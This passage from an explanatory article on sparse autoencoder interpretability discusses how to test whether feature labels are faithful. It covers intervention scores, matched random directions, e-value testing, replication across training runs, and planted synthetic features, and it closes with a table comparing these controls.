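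They also suggest why autoencoders might favour such cues. Suppose every reasoning text adds to the activations a fixed cue of size 1 and a varied part, also of size 1 overall, spread over 100 directions with about 0.1 in each. Suppose too that the dictionary has a feature for every direction and the sparsity penalty in effect subtracts 0.3 from each feature's activity. The cue shrinks to 0.7, while nearly all of the varied part disappears. Real dictionaries are less orderly, but the example shows how a feature could end up tracking "wait" rather than the reasoning around it.

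Writing such tests by hand is slow. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have AI agents propose rival labels and write prompts to distinguish between them. They report that this produces better labels than a single attempt. But an agent can only test the rivals it proposes, so shared prior knowledge remains a problem.

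*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used a simpler kind of label, a set of short word patterns with wildcards. A computer can check these patterns against a huge amount of text without a language model, so researchers don't need to choose a small sample of negatives. But word patterns can't express most concepts.

### Interventions

Only an intervention can show whether a feature does what its label suggests. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4's labels had little to no causal effect, but they tested labels for individual neurons rather than features.

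Puri and colleagues later tested both neurons and sparse autoencoder features. They changed the activity of one unit by several different factors while the network continued a random text, and a language model judged whether each continuation contained the labelled concept. If $R_0$ is the share of continuations with the concept when the unit is switched off, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest share at any factor, their faithfulness score is

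$$\frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

The average was about 0.01 for neurons in Gemma-2-2B and 0.17 for features from the smaller dictionary. If the concept never appears when the feature is switched off, 0.17 means it appears in 17 per cent of continuations at the best factor.

The low score for neurons agrees with Huang and colleagues' result. The advantage of features over neurons is less certain, because the researchers intervened on the two differently. They multiplied a neuron's existing activity, which changes little when that activity is near zero, but set features to multiples of their highest recorded activity. The main results also lack a random direction for comparison.

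A random direction needs to be of equal size, and equal length is an easy standard to beat because later layers may hardly respond to a random direction. Paulo and colleagues instead match interventions by how much they change the network's predictions, which they measure by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Their score is the average of

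$$\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{altered text}) - \log p(\text{label} \mid \text{normal text})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the scorer gives to the label after reading text that the network wrote with or without the intervention. Features of Gemma 2 9B scored higher than those of an untrained autoencoder, and higher than the same features with randomly assigned labels.

Those labels described a feature's effects rather than the text that activates it, and the two kinds of label can differ. In FADE, labels based on the words a feature promotes had the highest faithfulness (0.29, compared with 0.21 for labels based on activating text) but the lowest clarity (0.38). A label can therefore describe a feature's effects well but its activity poorly, so researchers should specify which they are testing.

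An intervention can also decide between rival labels. Suppose that researchers amplify feature 4127 and get these invented results:

| Change to the network | Continuations with an upper limit | Continuations about medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 2% |
| Random direction with the same KL divergence | 5% | 3% |
| Feature 4127 amplified | 34% | 4% |

The feature clearly promotes upper limits, and there is hardly any sign that it promotes medicine. Agreement between the labeller and the scorer about "medical dosage instructions" could not have produced this result. But if a language model judges which continuations count, prior knowledge it shares with the labeller and scorer could still affect the result.

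A test that removes a feature needs to measure the behaviour the label names rather than general damage to the network. In GPT-2, removing a single feature can raise perplexity, a measure of how badly the network predicts text, by 17 per cent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* traces many such effects to a few extremely large values in the activations. Because of these values, 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variation in the middle layers of the networks studied lies along a single direction. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction from several features whose components in other directions cancel out. Removing one of these features upsets the cancellation and harms the network's predictions, whatever the feature's label.

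The labels of these damaging features were often poor. For the 100 GPT-2 features that did the most damage when removed, Qwen's labels had an AUROC of 0.47 even with random negatives, compared with 0.75 for random features. The gap was smaller for Mistral's labels, which scored 0.67 on the damaging features and 0.71 on random ones. The researchers also tried to change grammatical agreement in Pythia-1.4B by editing five features. The edit never worked when they chose the five from the 50 most damaging features, but it worked 32 per cent of the time when they excluded features aligned with the dominant direction before choosing.

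Testing a whole dictionary this way raises the same problem of multiple tests as shuffling labels. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, proposes collecting evidence as e-values. In the simplest version, each comparison of the network with and without the feature multiplies a running total, which on average stays at or below 1 if the feature has no effect. Researchers can stop at any point without raising the error rate. With $m$ features and a false discovery rate of $q$, they accept the $r$ features with the largest totals, for the largest $r$ that satisfies

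$$e_{(r)} \ge \frac{m}{r\,q}$$

where $e_{(r)}$ is the $r$-th largest total. For 20,000 features and a rate of 5 per cent, a feature that passes alone needs a total of 400,000. If each comparison multiplies the total by 1.1, that takes 136 comparisons. The size of the dictionary therefore doesn't limit how strong the evidence can get, as the number of available labels did in the permutation test. But the test only establishes that the network needs the feature, and the damaging features of GPT-2 might well pass it.

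A feature can even have the predicted effect without being one of the network's own units. Suppose the network uses two directions $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, at right angles and of length 1, and the autoencoder learns the mixture

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Adding $10\,\mathbf{d}$ to the activations also adds about $7.1\,\mathbf{a}$, so the output moves towards whatever $\mathbf{a}$ represents. An approximate match may be enough in practice too, since Korznikov and colleagues found that a partly random dictionary edited facts about as well as a trained one.

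### Replication across training runs

If features are the network's own units, autoencoders trained from different random starts should learn the same ones. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Paulo and Belrose tested this in 2025 on Llama-3-8B and found that two autoencoders trained on the same data shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* counts a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with some direction in the other dictionary is at least 0.7. For GPT-2, the best match among the same number of random directions would typically reach only about 0.13, so such matches are not due to chance. In the five most affected networks, 47 to 63 per cent of all features were shared between runs, but only 5 to 11 per cent of the 50 most damaging ones were. The dominant direction also explains this difference,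 because each run can rebuild it from a different set of features.

A feature can fail to recur across training runs because of the training method. When the researchers added a penalty on the size of feature activity, the share of GPT-2's 50 most damaging features that recurred rose from 6 to 95 per cent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Another study cited in the paper found that individual features can differ between runs while the features as a group cover much the same directions. A feature that doesn't recur is a poor candidate for a unit of the network, but it may still respond to something real.

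A feature's recurrence across runs is stronger evidence when the matched features also have the same effect. Researchers found five features that changed grammatical agreement in Gemma-2-2B, then replaced them with their closest matches from another run. The edit worked 64.8 per cent of the time with the original features and 64.5 per cent with the matches. However, good performance doesn't guarantee such matches, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes.

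Training again removes the accidents of a single run, but it doesn't remove any circularity in the labels. Two runs on the same text are exposed to the same regularities, so even the single-token features of a network with random weights would probably recur. A labeller that misnames a feature in one run will also probably misname the matching feature in the other run in the same way.

### Planted features

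The remaining option is to use features that researchers build themselves. This removes all three forms of circularity, because the features are known before anyone trains an autoencoder or writes a label. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used artificial data made from 20 known features, each of which was absent with a set probability. With a probability of 0.9, for example, two of the 20 would be active at a time on average. Autoencoders generally failed to recover all the features unless the features were extremely sparse.

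Planted features can also expose a faulty test. Based on several checks, including comparisons with known features, Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using two of SAEBench's measures. One is the spurious-correlation test, on which a perfect dictionary scored below some trained ones. The other, Targeted Probe Perturbation, measures whether switching off the features chosen for one concept harms only that concept's classifier. Both rely on interventions, so an intervention doesn't by itself make a test valid.

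Planted features may not resemble real ones, so results on them may not carry over. An autoencoder that fails on 20 independent features might do better on text. A labeller that succeeds on rules invented by researchers might also fail on a real feature that nobody would think to invent.

| Control | Error it removes | Error it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples, same corpus | Testing on the examples used for labelling | Shared selection, shared concepts | Standard scoring |
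| Different corpus | Patterns peculiar to one collection | Shared concepts, easy negatives | Running the network on more text |
| Split by concept family | Labels that list the topics the labeller saw | Concepts unknown to both labeller and scorer | Grouping examples and labelling several times |
| Outside annotations | Influence of the features on the test | Concepts that nobody annotated | Annotators' time, unless suitable data exist |
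| Nearest silent examples | Labels that are too broad | Labels that are too narrow, lack of causal evidence | A search for similar text, then standard scoring |
| Edited text | Mistaking a cue word for a concept | Rival labels that nobody thought of | Writing and checking edits for each feature |
| Intervention, compared with a matched random direction | Labels that don't predict the feature's effects | Mixtures that steer the network but aren't its own units | Generating and judging text for each feature |
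| Another training run | Accidents of one run | Regularities of the text, wrong labels | Training another autoencoder |
| Planted features | All three forms of circularity, for those features | Differences between artificial and real features | Low for artificial data, higher for marked-up text |
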